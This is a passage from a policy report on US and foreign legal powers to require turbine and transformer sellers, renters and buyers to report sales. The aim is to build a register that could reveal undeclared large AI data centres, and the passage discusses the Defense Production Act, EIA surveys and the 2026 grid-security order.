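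Converted jet engines add to the supply. The American company ProEnergy builds 50 MW generating units around a type of engine core that once powered Boeing 747s. TechSpot's *AI data centers are turning to jet engines and diesel* puts its sales at more than 1 GW. A 100 MW site would need two of these units, and a 1 GW site would need 20, roughly ProEnergy's sales total. ProEnergy supplied Crusoe's 13 units and another eight, totaling about 400 MW, at xAI's site in Mississippi. The New York Times identified the xAI units from state permits and satellite images, according to Сизов (2026) in *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення старі реактивні двигуни*.

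A reporting duty on original manufacturers would work badly for converted or refurbished turbines, because the engine maker may have sold the core decades ago for use in an aircraft. The law should instead treat any company that converts or refurbishes a turbine as its manufacturer, and require a report when the unit leaves the workshop. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because the work takes specialist staff and a proper workshop. It would not cover turbines that owners resell as they are.

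### Used transformers

Evidence on used transformers is thinner, and much of it comes from companies that sell them. Refound gets its stock from power producers that are upgrading and from surplus left by solar and wind projects. Electrical Trader's *U.S. Power Transformer Market 2025* describes buyers turning to surplus and reconditioned units to avoid waiting for years. Neither gives a figure for the capacity on offer. Buyers do have reason to look for alternatives, as Kitco's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) reports that prices have risen by about 80 percent in five years and that the wait for some high-capacity units is up to four years.

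A 10 MW site needs only one modest transformer, which a buyer could probably find second-hand. A 100 MW site needs two or three 60 MVA transformers, and a 1 GW site needs about 18. To buy those 18 second-hand, a buyer would have to find units that work and have suitable voltages, in a market that depends on what other companies happen to discard.

### Following equipment after its first sale

The rented turbines at Colossus 2 show that rental alone can supply more than a gigawatt, but a register would need frequent updates to track such a fleet. According to Occam Edge, 18 of the turbines, totalling 374 MW, were due to reach Mississippi's 12-month limit for portable units during August 2026, so the operator had to remove, replace or obtain permits for them within the month.

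A buyer can also sell equipment before it is built. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. If the talks had failed, Chevron might have sold the turbines, or its place in the queue, to someone else. A resale duty should therefore apply from the time the equipment is ordered.

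A **serial-number register** would list each machine's rating, owner and location, and be updated throughout the machine's life. The main cost would be entering equipment already in use. This is manageable for large turbines, because manufacturers keep track of the ones they have sold. Large transformers are far more numerous, so the law could let owners register old ones when they first sell or move them. That would save money but leave most existing transformers unregistered for years. Because a workshop can replace a turbine's engine core during repairs, the register should track the whole generating unit and list the core's serial number separately. Owners would also have to report scrapping, or a scrapped machine's entry could be reused for another machine.

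Resale notices would keep the register current. Seller and buyer could each file a short form, so that the authority would see a mismatch if only one of them filed. If neither filed, it would learn of the sale only when someone noticed the machine in the wrong place. The cost per sale would be trivial compared with the price of a turbine. Equipment can also change hands when the company that owns it is sold, which a notice tied to equipment sales would miss, so the law should treat a change of control as a resale.

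Brokers often know the buyer and seller before a deal is complete, which makes them useful reporters. Under the federal cash rule, an agent who receives more than $10,000 in cash from a client must report it, unless the agent spends it all within 15 days in another reportable transaction and tells the seller who the client is. A similar rule could require brokers of power equipment to report their clients or make sure that the seller's report names them. This would burden small firms without compliance staff, and owners could avoid it by dealing with each other directly.

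Rental companies would find the duty easier. They already need to know where their turbines are in order to bill and maintain them, so a notice each time a unit arrives at or leaves a site would cost little. The cash rule sets a precedent by treating rentals as transactions, just like sales. A customer could still move a unit or sublet it, so the rental contract would need to forbid doing either without notice. If a legislature added only one duty to the reporting of new orders, this would be a good choice, because it is cheap and covers a route that can supply a gigawatt.

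### Other sources of power

Some demand would move to smaller engines, fuel cells and batteries. The Finnish company Wärtsilä has taken orders for about 3 GW of gas engines from American data centres since spring 2025, according to Estadão's *Data centers de IA recorrem a turbinas usadas*. Cummins has sold data centres more than 39 GW of generators, according to TechSpot. Data centres have traditionally used such machines for backup, though, and manufacturers design standby models to run for limited hours. Crusoe is buying 12 gigawatt-hours of batteries, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe Buys Batteries That Last for Days to Power New Data Centers* (2026). These could run a 100 MW site for five days, but would need another power source to charge them. A law whose threshold applied to any kind of generating capacity, not just gas turbines, would cover the engines and fuel cells.

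### Shortage or concealment

Most developers who buy used, small or rented equipment do so to save time. Crusoe's vice president of energy business development told S&P Global that the company installed turbines at Abilene because the grid had approved about 200 MW and Oracle wanted 300 MW. An analyst quoted by Сизов estimates that converted jet engines can get a data centre running within 24 months, while a 100 MW grid connection in Northern Virginia takes about seven years. A sponsored article in Power Magazine cites an estimate that each month of delay can cost a developer $14.2 million.

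Buying used equipment is therefore weak evidence of concealment. Suppose that 30 percent of ordinary AI sites and 60 percent of hidden ones bought used turbines, and that one site in 1,000 was hidden. Learning that a site had bought them would raise the chance that it was hidden from one in 1,000 to about one in 500. An authority that investigated every such buyer would spend nearly all its time on ordinary companies that didn't want to wait for new equipment.

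Once resale and rental notices were compulsory, a regulator could look for missing or contradictory ones. A developer in a hurry has good reason to buy a used turbine but little reason to hide the purchase, unless it wants to keep its plans from competitors or avoid an air permit.

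## Legal powers to require reports within a country

No US federal law appears to require a transformer maker to tell the government which AI site it is supplying. Four existing powers come close to requiring this. The last column of the table covers the case that is hardest for most of them, in which an American factory sells a transformer to an American company for a private AI site.

| Power | Who must answer | How often | Maximum penalty | Covers the sale? |
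|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Any person | Whenever the president requires | $10,000 fine and one year in prison | Yes, if the purpose is national defence |
| Energy Information Administration surveys | Energy suppliers and major energy consumers | Usually monthly or yearly | Daily civil fines, and criminal fines for wilful refusal | The site must answer, but the transformer maker may not have to |
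| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Any person under US jurisdiction | While the emergency lasts | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison | No, without a foreign interest |
| Section 232 trade investigations | Nobody, unless the government adds section 705 | Once per investigation | None of its own | Only as background |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards defence needs. Section 705 lets the president demand reports from any person, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this power to run industry surveys that companies must answer. BIS could use such a survey to ask a transformer maker for its orders, including the buyers, ratings and addresses, and ask contractors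 and rental companies the same questions.

The information must help the government administer the Act, which under section 705 expressly includes studying whether industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to cover energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress also designated energy as a strategic and critical material (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In June 2022, President Joe Biden used another part of the Act to declare transformers and other grid components essential to the national defence.

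BIS could therefore justify asking who is buying transformers and how long utilities and military bases wait for them. Its case would be weaker if its real aim was to find undeclared AI clusters, unless it could show why those matter to defence too. The president must also make sure that no other agency already has adequate data, so a good energy survey of data centres would narrow what BIS could ask.

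It is unclear whether the Act is still in force. Most of its powers expired on 30 September 2025, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. A November law revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The 2026 edition gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. Section 705 is not among the few sections that never expire.

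It is unclear whether Congress has renewed the Act since then. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a temporary spending package moved the expiry of a cybersecurity law to 11 December, and the package may have extended the DPA as well. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the government spending the Act's money in October, and Newsroom America lists a new survey of about 500 manufacturers by BIS and the Pentagon in November. Neither shows that the Act was renewed, because agencies can often spend committed money after a law lapses and the survey may have another legal basis.

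A lapse might affect section 705 less than the rest of the Act. The section gives the president this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would mean until at least 30 September 2028. But a company that received a survey after a lapse could argue that section 705 had expired with the provisions around it, or that the government doesn't need information to administer an Act with no working powers left. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, so a permanent register would need a more stable legal basis.

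### The 2023 AI order and the rule that did not follow

The US government has already tried to use section 705 on AI clusters. In an executive order signed on 30 October 2023, Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

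The interim threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training, which gives:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s

Three 60 MVA transformers could supply a cluster of that size. If the faster 8-bit arithmetic counted, about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold.

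In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports regular. US companies would have notified BIS every quarter if they had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The proposal raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be over the thresholds. Critics objected that Congress wrote the DPA to mobilise industry, not to regularly supervise a commercial technology.

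No court ruled on the dispute. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. No final rule appears to have followed.

The revocation removed BIS's instructions but did not change section 705, so a later president could issue the same order again. The 2023 approach relied on cluster owners to report, and any owner who didn't would have been missing from the government's list. To help find such owners, BIS could have questioned turbine and transformer makers under the same section and compared their answers with the owners' reports.

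### The Energy Information Administration

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, exists because of the 1973 oil embargo. Maksimov recounts in *Information Is Power* that the government had relied on voluntary reports from the energy industry and could not say how bad the shortage was. A 1974 law therefore requires reports from businesses "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption".

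A 100 MW AI site is plainly a major energy consumer, but a transformer maker is harder to classify because it sells equipment, not energy. EIA already requires makers and importers of solar modules to report their shipments, which is a useful precedent. EIA could argue that a gas turbine generates electricity just as a solar module does, and that a transformer is a necessary part of supplying it. This argument is good for turbines and generators but more doubtful for transformers. However, EIA collects the solar reports to produce market statistics, so they are not a precedent for making sellers name each site.

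EIA's other surveys do not record equipment sales. Its ten electric power surveys go to organisations that produce, transmit, deliver or sell electricity, or that keep the power system reliable (EIA, 2025). The annual form for generators covers plants of 1 MW or more that have a grid connection, so an AI site that runs entirely on its own turbines can fall outside it. A separate survey of manufacturers, which EIA (2026) proposes to run annually, covers the energy that factories consume, so a transformer maker in the sample would report its own energy use but nothing about its customers.

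In March 2026 EIA launched pilot studies of data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) explained that companies could decline because the pilots ran under a general paperwork approval that allows only voluntary questions. According to Warren's office (2026), the agency's head wrote in the same correspondence that EIA planned a mandatory survey.

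The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a data centre energy survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the form would go to data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours and about $1.16 million a year on it, or roughly nine hours and $830 each. According to a Taiwanese summary of the plans, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to file. The notice does not state whether answering would be compulsory. Comments close on 26 January 2027.

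Even a compulsory survey would not give an AI authority a list of sites to check. EIA proposes to collect the data under a confidentiality law for official statistics, which lets it publish only totals and bars it from sharing individual answers with other agencies for enforcement. An authority could compare the total electricity used by data centres with the capacity that suppliers had sold, but it could not find out from EIA which site accounted for a difference.

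On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mainly about permits and grid costs. Utilities will have to report the electricity they sell to data centres separately, according to a fact sheet cited in Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the law directs EIA to change an existing annual form for utilities so that it covers computing sites. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) adds that utilities must obtain financial guarantees or other funding from the operator before they build or upgrade anything for a covered site. A utility will therefore need to know early who the operator is, though the operator may be renting the chips to someone else. None of these duties applies to equipment makers.

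Maksimov, writing before the November proposal, wanted Congress to make data centre reporting mandatory, because a plan that depends on EIA's own priorities can change with the agency's leadership or budget. AI sites would have to report electricity used for training separately from electricity used to run finished models, a breakdown that no equipment supplier could provide. *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, an earlier article by Maksimov for the same advocacy group, ARI, also lists power sources and backup systems among the things to report. If the form asked for the serial numbers of large generators and transformers, an authority with access to the answers could match them to the sellers' records.

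### Foreign threats and imports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 carries much heavier penalties, but the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government can then require anyone under US jurisdiction to keep records and report under oath on transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

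Suppose a South Korean company makes a transformer and ships it to a data centre developer in Ohio. During a suitable emergency, the US government could demand the importer's records of the sale. This power would cover many sales, because the United States imports most of its large transformers. If the developer bought an American transformer from an American company, the power would not apply, because there would be no foreign interest in the property and a data centre in Ohio is not in itself a foreign threat. Buyers could therefore avoid a reporting duty based on this power by buying domestically.

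The government has used the Act for a know-your-customer duty before. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and the department proposed the rules three years later. The proposed rules did not cover American customers, for the same reason. The August 2026 bulk-power order also declares an emergency and concerns equipment from abroad.

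Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 also depends on a foreign element, since it directs the Commerce Department to investigate whether imports of a product threaten national security. The department has 270 days to report, and the president may then restrict the imports. In 2020 the department investigated imports of transformers and the steel cores inside them.

An investigation like this can show a market in useful detail, including what kinds of customer are buying. The department can invite companies to give evidence, but when it has wanted to compel answers it has used section 705 of the DPA, as it did for uranium in 2018. The investigation also ends with the report to the president, so an AI authority would get a snapshot of the transformer trade that would be out of date by the time buyers placed orders for the next year's campuses.

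### Paperwork review and the courts

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, even a federal agency with a clear power to ask questions needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. The agency normally has to take public comments twice, first for 60 days and then for 30. An approval lasts at most three years, and nobody can be punished for ignoring a form that lacks a valid one. The requirement would apply even to a survey of the three main makers of large gas turbines, because the regulations presume that questions to all or most of an industry involve at least ten people.

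This mattered in 2024, when EIA tried to survey cryptocurrency mines. In January it obtained emergency approval, which let it skip the usual public comments, and it warned miners that they could be fined for not answering. An industry group and the mining company Riot sued on 22 February, arguing that there was no emergency. A federal judge in Texas halted the survey the next day, without requiring them to show that EIA lacked the power to question miners. EIA agreed to abandon the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with public comments.

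A statute's purpose also limits the reports an agency can require. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to persuade a court that the Defense Production Act covers a permanent AI register, and the Energy Information Administration would have to persuade one that a transformer maker is engaged in energy supply.

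Constitutional objections look weaker, provided the reports are factual and confidential. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but in *Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand reports from companies if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. In 1974 it upheld a rule requiring banks to report large domestic cash transactions, which is similar to what an equipment law would require of sellers. Surprise audits need more care, and a transformer maker should be able to get a neutral review of the demand before being punished for refusing it. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no opportunity for such a review.

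The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts have generally accepted forms that require companies to give plain facts about their business, but they have been stricter about public statements. In a dispute over minerals from central African war zones, a federal appeals court held in 2014, and again in 2015, that the government could not force companies to announce that their products had "not been found to be" conflict free. The court left most of the duty to investigate and report in place. Requiring a confidential form with a transformer's rating, buyer and address should therefore be fairly safe. A law that made sellers publicly label a customer's site as suspicious would probably be challenged and might well be struck down.

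### The European Union and Japan

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating data centres, but not their suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, the US has no legally binding energy standards for running private data centres. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report every year, and a 2024 regulation requires the reports to include the names of the owner and operator, the location, the installed computing power and the energy used. The reporting threshold is 500 kilowatts, half the one EIA has proposed. Each member state sets its own penalties.

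Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The form has no field for who rents the computers, and the directive places no duty on the company that sold the transformers. If a German factory sold four transformers to a developer that never registered its site, no report under the directive would reveal the sale.

Japan is home to the turbine maker Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and the country's industry ministry runs a monthly production survey that covers turbines and transformers. Manufacturers in the survey must report their output and sales, and under the Statistics Act they can be fined up to 500,000 yen for refusing. This duty falls on the right companies, but the survey collects quantities and values, not the names of buyers. The Act also limits the use of the companies' answers largely to statistics.

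A newer Japanese law, the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, lets ministers ask companies that make, import or sell important goods about their supply chains, but the companies only have to make an effort to answer. It also requires designated infrastructure companies, such as large electricity suppliers, to notify the government before they install certain critical equipment and to name the supplier. A private AI site that bought its own turbines would not have to give this notice merely because it was large.

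### What a new statute would need

Section 705 of the DPA comes closest to a supplier reporting duty, because it is the only one of the US powers that clearly covers a sale between two American companies. If it is in force, it could support a one-off survey of who has ordered large turbines and transformers over the past few years. The survey would be worth doing before designing a permanent scheme, because it would show how often sellers know the end user. EIA would be the better institution for a permanent register, because its powers have no expiry date and it already runs compulsory surveys, but Congress would have to settle its authority over equipment makers.

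A new statute should name the locating and measuring of large computing sites as one of its purposes, so that the agency would not have to present the register as a study of energy or defence. The central duty could be short:

*Anyone who makes, imports, rebuilds, rents out or sells covered power equipment for use in the United States shall report each transaction, the buyer and the place of installation. The buyer shall report the operator of the site and the principal users of its computing capacity, and any later change in either.*

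Chips improve too quickly for Congress to keep rewriting the equipment thresholds, so the agency could set them by regulation. The statute would also have to let the agency use individual reports to investigate sites, or the register could have the same restriction as EIA's proposed survey. American companies have not had to file with the Treasury's register of beneficial owners since March 2025, so the new agency would need to collect ownership information itself.

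The penalty should increase with the value of the transaction. At Bot Mutiny's price of $2 million per megawatt, a new 50 MW turbine costs about $100 million, so a $10,000 fine is 0.01 percent of the price, while a 1 percent fine would be $1 million. Congress could also exempt the first version of the form from the usual paperwork review, or set a deadline for that review, while keeping the seller's right to challenge a demand.

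Supporters of such a law may be tempted to present it as a response to the transformer shortage to get it passed. The December 2026 law passed by 62 votes to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House, and much of its appeal lay in protecting households from higher electricity bills. A bill about the shortage might attract similar support. But if the shortage were its only stated purpose, an agency that later used the reports to look for hidden AI clusters would face the same objection as BIS does under the DPA.

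## Grid-security rules as an institutional base

A new equipment register could build on existing grid-security work. The US Energy Department has been examining foreign-made grid equipment since at least 2019, because officials fear that another country could use it to sabotage the power supply. Under the August 2026 bulk-power order, the department may soon keep lists of trusted vendors and suspect machines. An AI authority might be able to borrow those lists or the department's legal definitions or staff.

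### The transformer sent to Sandia

In August 2019 the Chinese company JiangSu HuaPeng shipped a transformer weighing 500,000 pounds (about 227 tonnes) from Shanghai to Houston. According to Vice's *The mysterious case of the missing 250 ton Chinese power transformer*, the transformer cost nearly $3 million and was meant for a Colorado substation of the Western Area Power Administration, an agency within the Energy Department. The agency sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico instead.

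News reports called this a seizure, but E&E News' *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* cites sources who disagreed because the buyer was part of the department that wanted to examine the transformer. It also reports that American companies had made most of the transformer's digital controls. The country where the tank was built was therefore a poor guide to who made the electronics, which hackers are most likely to target.

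Chinese transformers were fairly new to the American grid. Mabee (2021), a private complaint to the federal energy regulator, quotes an Energy Department counterintelligence official who said more than 200 had arrived in ten years and none before that. The department could examine this one because a federal agency had bought it, but it would have needed a legal power to intervene if the buyer had been a private developer.

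### The 2020 orders

President Trump created such a power on 1 May 2020 by declaring an emergency over foreign grid equipment. According to a Department of Energy summary that July, the order mainly prohibited buying, importing, transferring or installing grid equipment in which a "foreign adversary" had an interest if the deal posed an undue risk. The Energy Secretary could also publish lists of "pre-qualified" equipment and vendors.

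The department gave the pre-qualification and testing work to its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), according to Nextgov's *Feds to oversee grid supply chain effort* (2020). Power Magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security* reports that the department missed the order's 150-day deadline for the rules and was still reading 98 public comments in October. Meanwhile, the department told companies on its website that "as of today, no equipment is prohibited", according to Martin's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (2026).

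Lenders reacted anyway. Martin describes some who made developers promise to pay for replacing any equipment the government might later reject, and others who asked for cybersecurity audits. Developers also bought somewhat less Chinese equipment for a while, especially transformers and batteries. Lenders could similarly help enforce a supplier reporting law by refusing to release money until a developer had filed its reports.

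On 17 December 2020 Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette issued the only prohibition under the order. According to Foley's *Grid Security Redux* (2026), the prohibition named only China as an adversary and covered only equipment directly serving critical defence facilities. It applied to utilities that the department had notified individually.

President Biden suspended the May order for 90 days on 20 January 2021, according to the Department of Energy's *Securing Critical Electric Infrastructure*. The American Public Power Association says Biden then revoked Brouillette's prohibition. The department asked the industry for comments again in April. The May order had lasted less than nine months. An AI register that lasted only that long could not follow even one large transformer from order to delivery.

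### What the August 2026 order prohibits

Trump issued a new order on the subject on 26 August 2026. It is numbered 14420 in the White House's copy, a number many law firms repeat, but 14421 in the Federal Register's. The two texts are the same, and McGuireWoods treats 14421 as a renumbering of 14420.

The order appears at first to ban foreign grid equipment outright, but a transaction is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

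1. Somebody buys, imports, transfers or installs listed equipment that was made outside the United States.
2. The transaction began after 26 August 2026.
3. A foreign country or national has an interest in the property, which can be as little as an interest in the supply contract.
4. The Energy Secretary has determined that a company tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment or an associated critical component, software or service.
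5. The Secretary has also determined that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption, an undue risk of catastrophic harm to infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

The Secretary must coordinate these determinations with the White House budget office and consult the director of national intelligence and the secretaries of war, commerce and homeland security. Martin counted 24 countries under the arms embargoes that define a Covered Foreign Entity by default.

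A Chinese transformer meets the fourth condition but stays legal until the Secretary finds a risk. A South Korean transformer usually does not meet that condition unless it has a critical Chinese component. The Secretary can also license a prohibited transaction, or approve it on condition that the parties reduce the risk. Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026) therefore advises that the order places no immediate obligations on private parties.

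The second condition is vague. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that the order does not define when a transaction is "initiated". If a developer reserved a factory slot in July and signed the purchase contract in October, either date might count. Installation also counts as a transaction, and Morgan Lewis warns that owners may be unable to install Chinese equipment already in the country. A reporting law could avoid this confusion by naming the event that triggers each report, such as a signature or a shipment.

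### Trusted vendors and installed equipment

The Secretary may publish a list of pre-qualified equipment and vendors, whose sales would be exempt from the prohibition. The Secretary can still block a particular sale by a listed vendor.

The order also covers equipment that owners acquired or installed before it took effect. After making the same determinations, the Secretary may require owners to identify, monitor, secure, disconnect or remove it. Before ordering the more disruptive steps, the Secretary must consider the effects on reliability and safety, whether secure replacements exist and whether essential services can continue.

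The order directs the Secretary to identify equipment of concern and to send the president recommendations on ways to "identify, inventory, isolate, monitor, or replace" it. Foley describes this as adding an explicit duty to make an inventory, but the order requires only recommendations about one. Any inventory that followed would cover suspect machines with links to covered countries and leave out most others.

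The order gave the department 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish rules. The Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) announced a request for information in September, and comments closed on 9 October. The department appears not to have published a draft rule by early December, and the missed deadline in 2020 is a reason to expect delay. Recommendations on federal purchasing are due by 22 February 2027.

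Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) lists what the department asked about installed equipment, including the manufacturer, country of manufacture, software version, remote-access routes and time needed for a replacement. The department also asked what information owners commonly lack, so it does not assume they know where their machines came from.

### The April 2026 determination

On 20 April 2026, President Trump found under section 303 of the Defense Production Act that grid equipment is essential to national defence and that American factories cannot make enough of it. Govly's *Presidential Determination to Expand Domestic Grid Infrastructure and Supply Chain Capacity* (2026) summarises the finding, which covers transformers, circuit breakers, substations, core steel and the tools to make them. The finding lets the Energy Secretary pay for new capacity through purchases and other financial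 support.

It does not require manufacturers to report their customers. It could still help a government that wanted to ask for this information, because it supports the argument that a survey of transformer orders serves national defence. The department could also write a reporting clause into its funding contracts, though only manufacturers that accepted the funding would have to comply.

The finding suits AI monitoring better than the August order in one respect, because it covers equipment from any manufacturer. It also covers distribution transformers (Department of Energy, 2026), which lower the voltage for local users and which the August order mostly leaves out. Govly's summary does not mention turbines or cooling equipment.

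### What manufacturers and utilities think of the August order

In the first reactions to the order, the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, promised to work with the department, according to Utility Dive. Bridget Bartol of the manufacturers' association NEMA called the order an "update and expansion" of the 2020 one but warned of confusion in the market. Bartol wanted to know what it means for a covered entity to have "designed and developed" software.

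Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* reports that lawyers expected projects to become slower and more expensive. Clifford Chance adds that a developer who has to remove equipment could default on its grid connection, power sales and financing agreements, and the order offers no compensation. However, Deseret News (2026) reports that Rocky Mountain Power in Utah does not expect higher rates, because it began removing foreign security threats years ago.

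By November, the main complaint was about method. In *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026), companies said they supported the aim but that the department should judge equipment by what it does and can do, rather than where it comes from. They would have less reason to make this complaint about an AI register, because it would apply to American and Chinese transformers alike. They could still object to the cost and the loss of confidentiality.

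The long waits for transformers give their objections some weight. *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026) estimates that about 80 percent of large transformers have historically been imported. A rule that stops deliveries while officials check them would lengthen the waits, but one that only requires a report would not if sellers could ship after filing it.

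### The Chinese reply and the inverter findings

Chinese commentators dismissed the order the day after Trump signed it. *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes two analysts who said the order would worsen the transformer shortage and raise electricity bills. No official Chinese response to the order appears to be public, but the commerce ministry condemned a US ban on new models of foreign-made inverters in July, according to CCPIT's *China opposes US over import ban* (2026).

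The analysts' best evidence concerned inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses. American national laboratories had inspected about 30 Chinese-made inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documents. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that the Energy Department judged both cases non-malicious. Reuters adds that the department gave the analysis to some energy companies but did not publish it.

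One of the analysts told Chi that these findings had "cleared Chinese equipment of suspicion". That is too strong. Even if the laboratories had picked the 30 inverters at random, finding no malicious one would be consistent with a rate of up to about 10 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At any higher rate, the chance of finding none would be less than 5 percent. The inspection also did not cover transformers or turbines. But the order gives no example of a real backdoor and warns only that foreign equipment "might have" one.

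Engineers can open an inverter to look for a hidden radio, but this kind of inspection would be of little use to an AI authority because opening a transformer doesn't show which company's chips it will power.

### Which AI equipment the order covers

The order's equipment list would exclude much of what an AI site uses, though it looks promising for AI monitoring. It covers only items in the substations, control rooms and generating stations of the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation "needed to maintain electric system reliability". The table gives a cautious reading of how the list applies to a private AI site, but the department's rules could change this.

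| Equipment | On the list? | Likely position at an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers | Yes | Covered if the site's substation counts as part of the bulk-power system |
| Gas turbines | Yes | Doubtful if the turbines supply only the site |
| Backup generators | Yes | Doubtful, because a data centre is not a generating station |
| Uninterruptible power supplies (batteries for short outages) | Only those supporting critical infrastructure | Depends on whether the data centre counts as critical infrastructure |
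| Chillers and cooling towers | No | Outside |

Whether the order covers turbines matters most, because supplier reports are especially valuable for sites like Colossus 2 that run their own. The order may not apply to those turbines, because they do little for the reliability of the public grid.

The order also excludes local distribution and sets its limit for transmission lines in volts, at 69 kilovolts (kV), with no limit in megawatts. Large sites will usually be above that voltage because of the current they would otherwise need. For the three-phase supply that such sites use:

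current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

The 171 MVA site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 2,900 amperes at 34.5 kV, a common distribution voltage, but only about 700 at 138 kV. The 5,000-chip cluster would draw about 130 amperes at 34.5 kV, which a distribution line can carry. The order would therefore miss clusters of this size, which satellites may also miss.

Another clause excludes unlisted items and items with broader uses unrelated to the order's security concerns. It excludes chillers on both grounds, since they are unlisted and can cool hospitals as well as data centres.

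### The maker and the user

Under the order, officials investigate who made the equipment, while an AI authority would need to know who will use it. If an undeclared AI developer buys transformers from an American factory, the order does not apply, however suspicious the buyer, because the equipment is not foreign. The emergency powers behind the order would not cover such a sale either. Yet the order may apply when a well-known utility buys Chinese transformers for an ordinary substation, even though their purpose is clear.

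Martin reports that the administration is considering a similar ban on Chinese equipment in data centres. That could give officials a reason to ask data centre owners what equipment they have installed, perhaps including cooling plant. But the ban would still depend on who made the equipment, so officials would not need the tenant's name to enforce it.

The two tasks also require information from different companies. In a comment to the Energy Department, PSE (2021) argued that asking utilities about the origin of hardware and software was "time-consuming and ineffective", and that manufacturers should supply the answers. For AI monitoring, the manufacturer often lacks the needed information, as with Entergy's turbines in Louisiana.

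### What an AI authority could reuse

Equipment definitions would be the easiest part of the grid-security rules to borrow. Companies are already working out what "substation transformer" and "generation turbine" mean in practice, and an AI law could use the same terms. It would have to add size thresholds and cooling equipment, and drop the restriction to the public grid.

An authority could use **vendor files** to identify who has to report. A company that applies for pre-qualification will probably have to disclose its owners, factories and main subcontractors. Utilities already hold some of this information because, as Morgan Lewis notes, reliability standard CIP-013-2 requires them to assess their suppliers' cybersecurity risks. But pre-qualification exists to spare trusted vendors a review of each sale, and a register of AI equipment needs a record of every large sale, including theirs.

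An **inventory** could supply the register's first records of old equipment if the department recorded each machine's rating, serial number and address, and included equipment from every country. Chi cites a count of more than 8,000 high-power transformers arriving from China in the first ten months of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the official's figure of 200 in a decade unless the two counts covered transformers of different sizes, so ratings would matter for the department's own purposes too.

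CESER's staff may be the most valuable part of this institutional base. Its engineers could tell whether an order fits its stated purpose, a check nobody made on the Siemens turbines for Taman. The office also has to learn how to trace foreign ownership and control through a supply chain, and many of the methods for finding who owns a transformer maker also work for a transformer buyer. Staff would need training to recognise AI sites, and the office would need enough people to keep the new work from displacing grid security.

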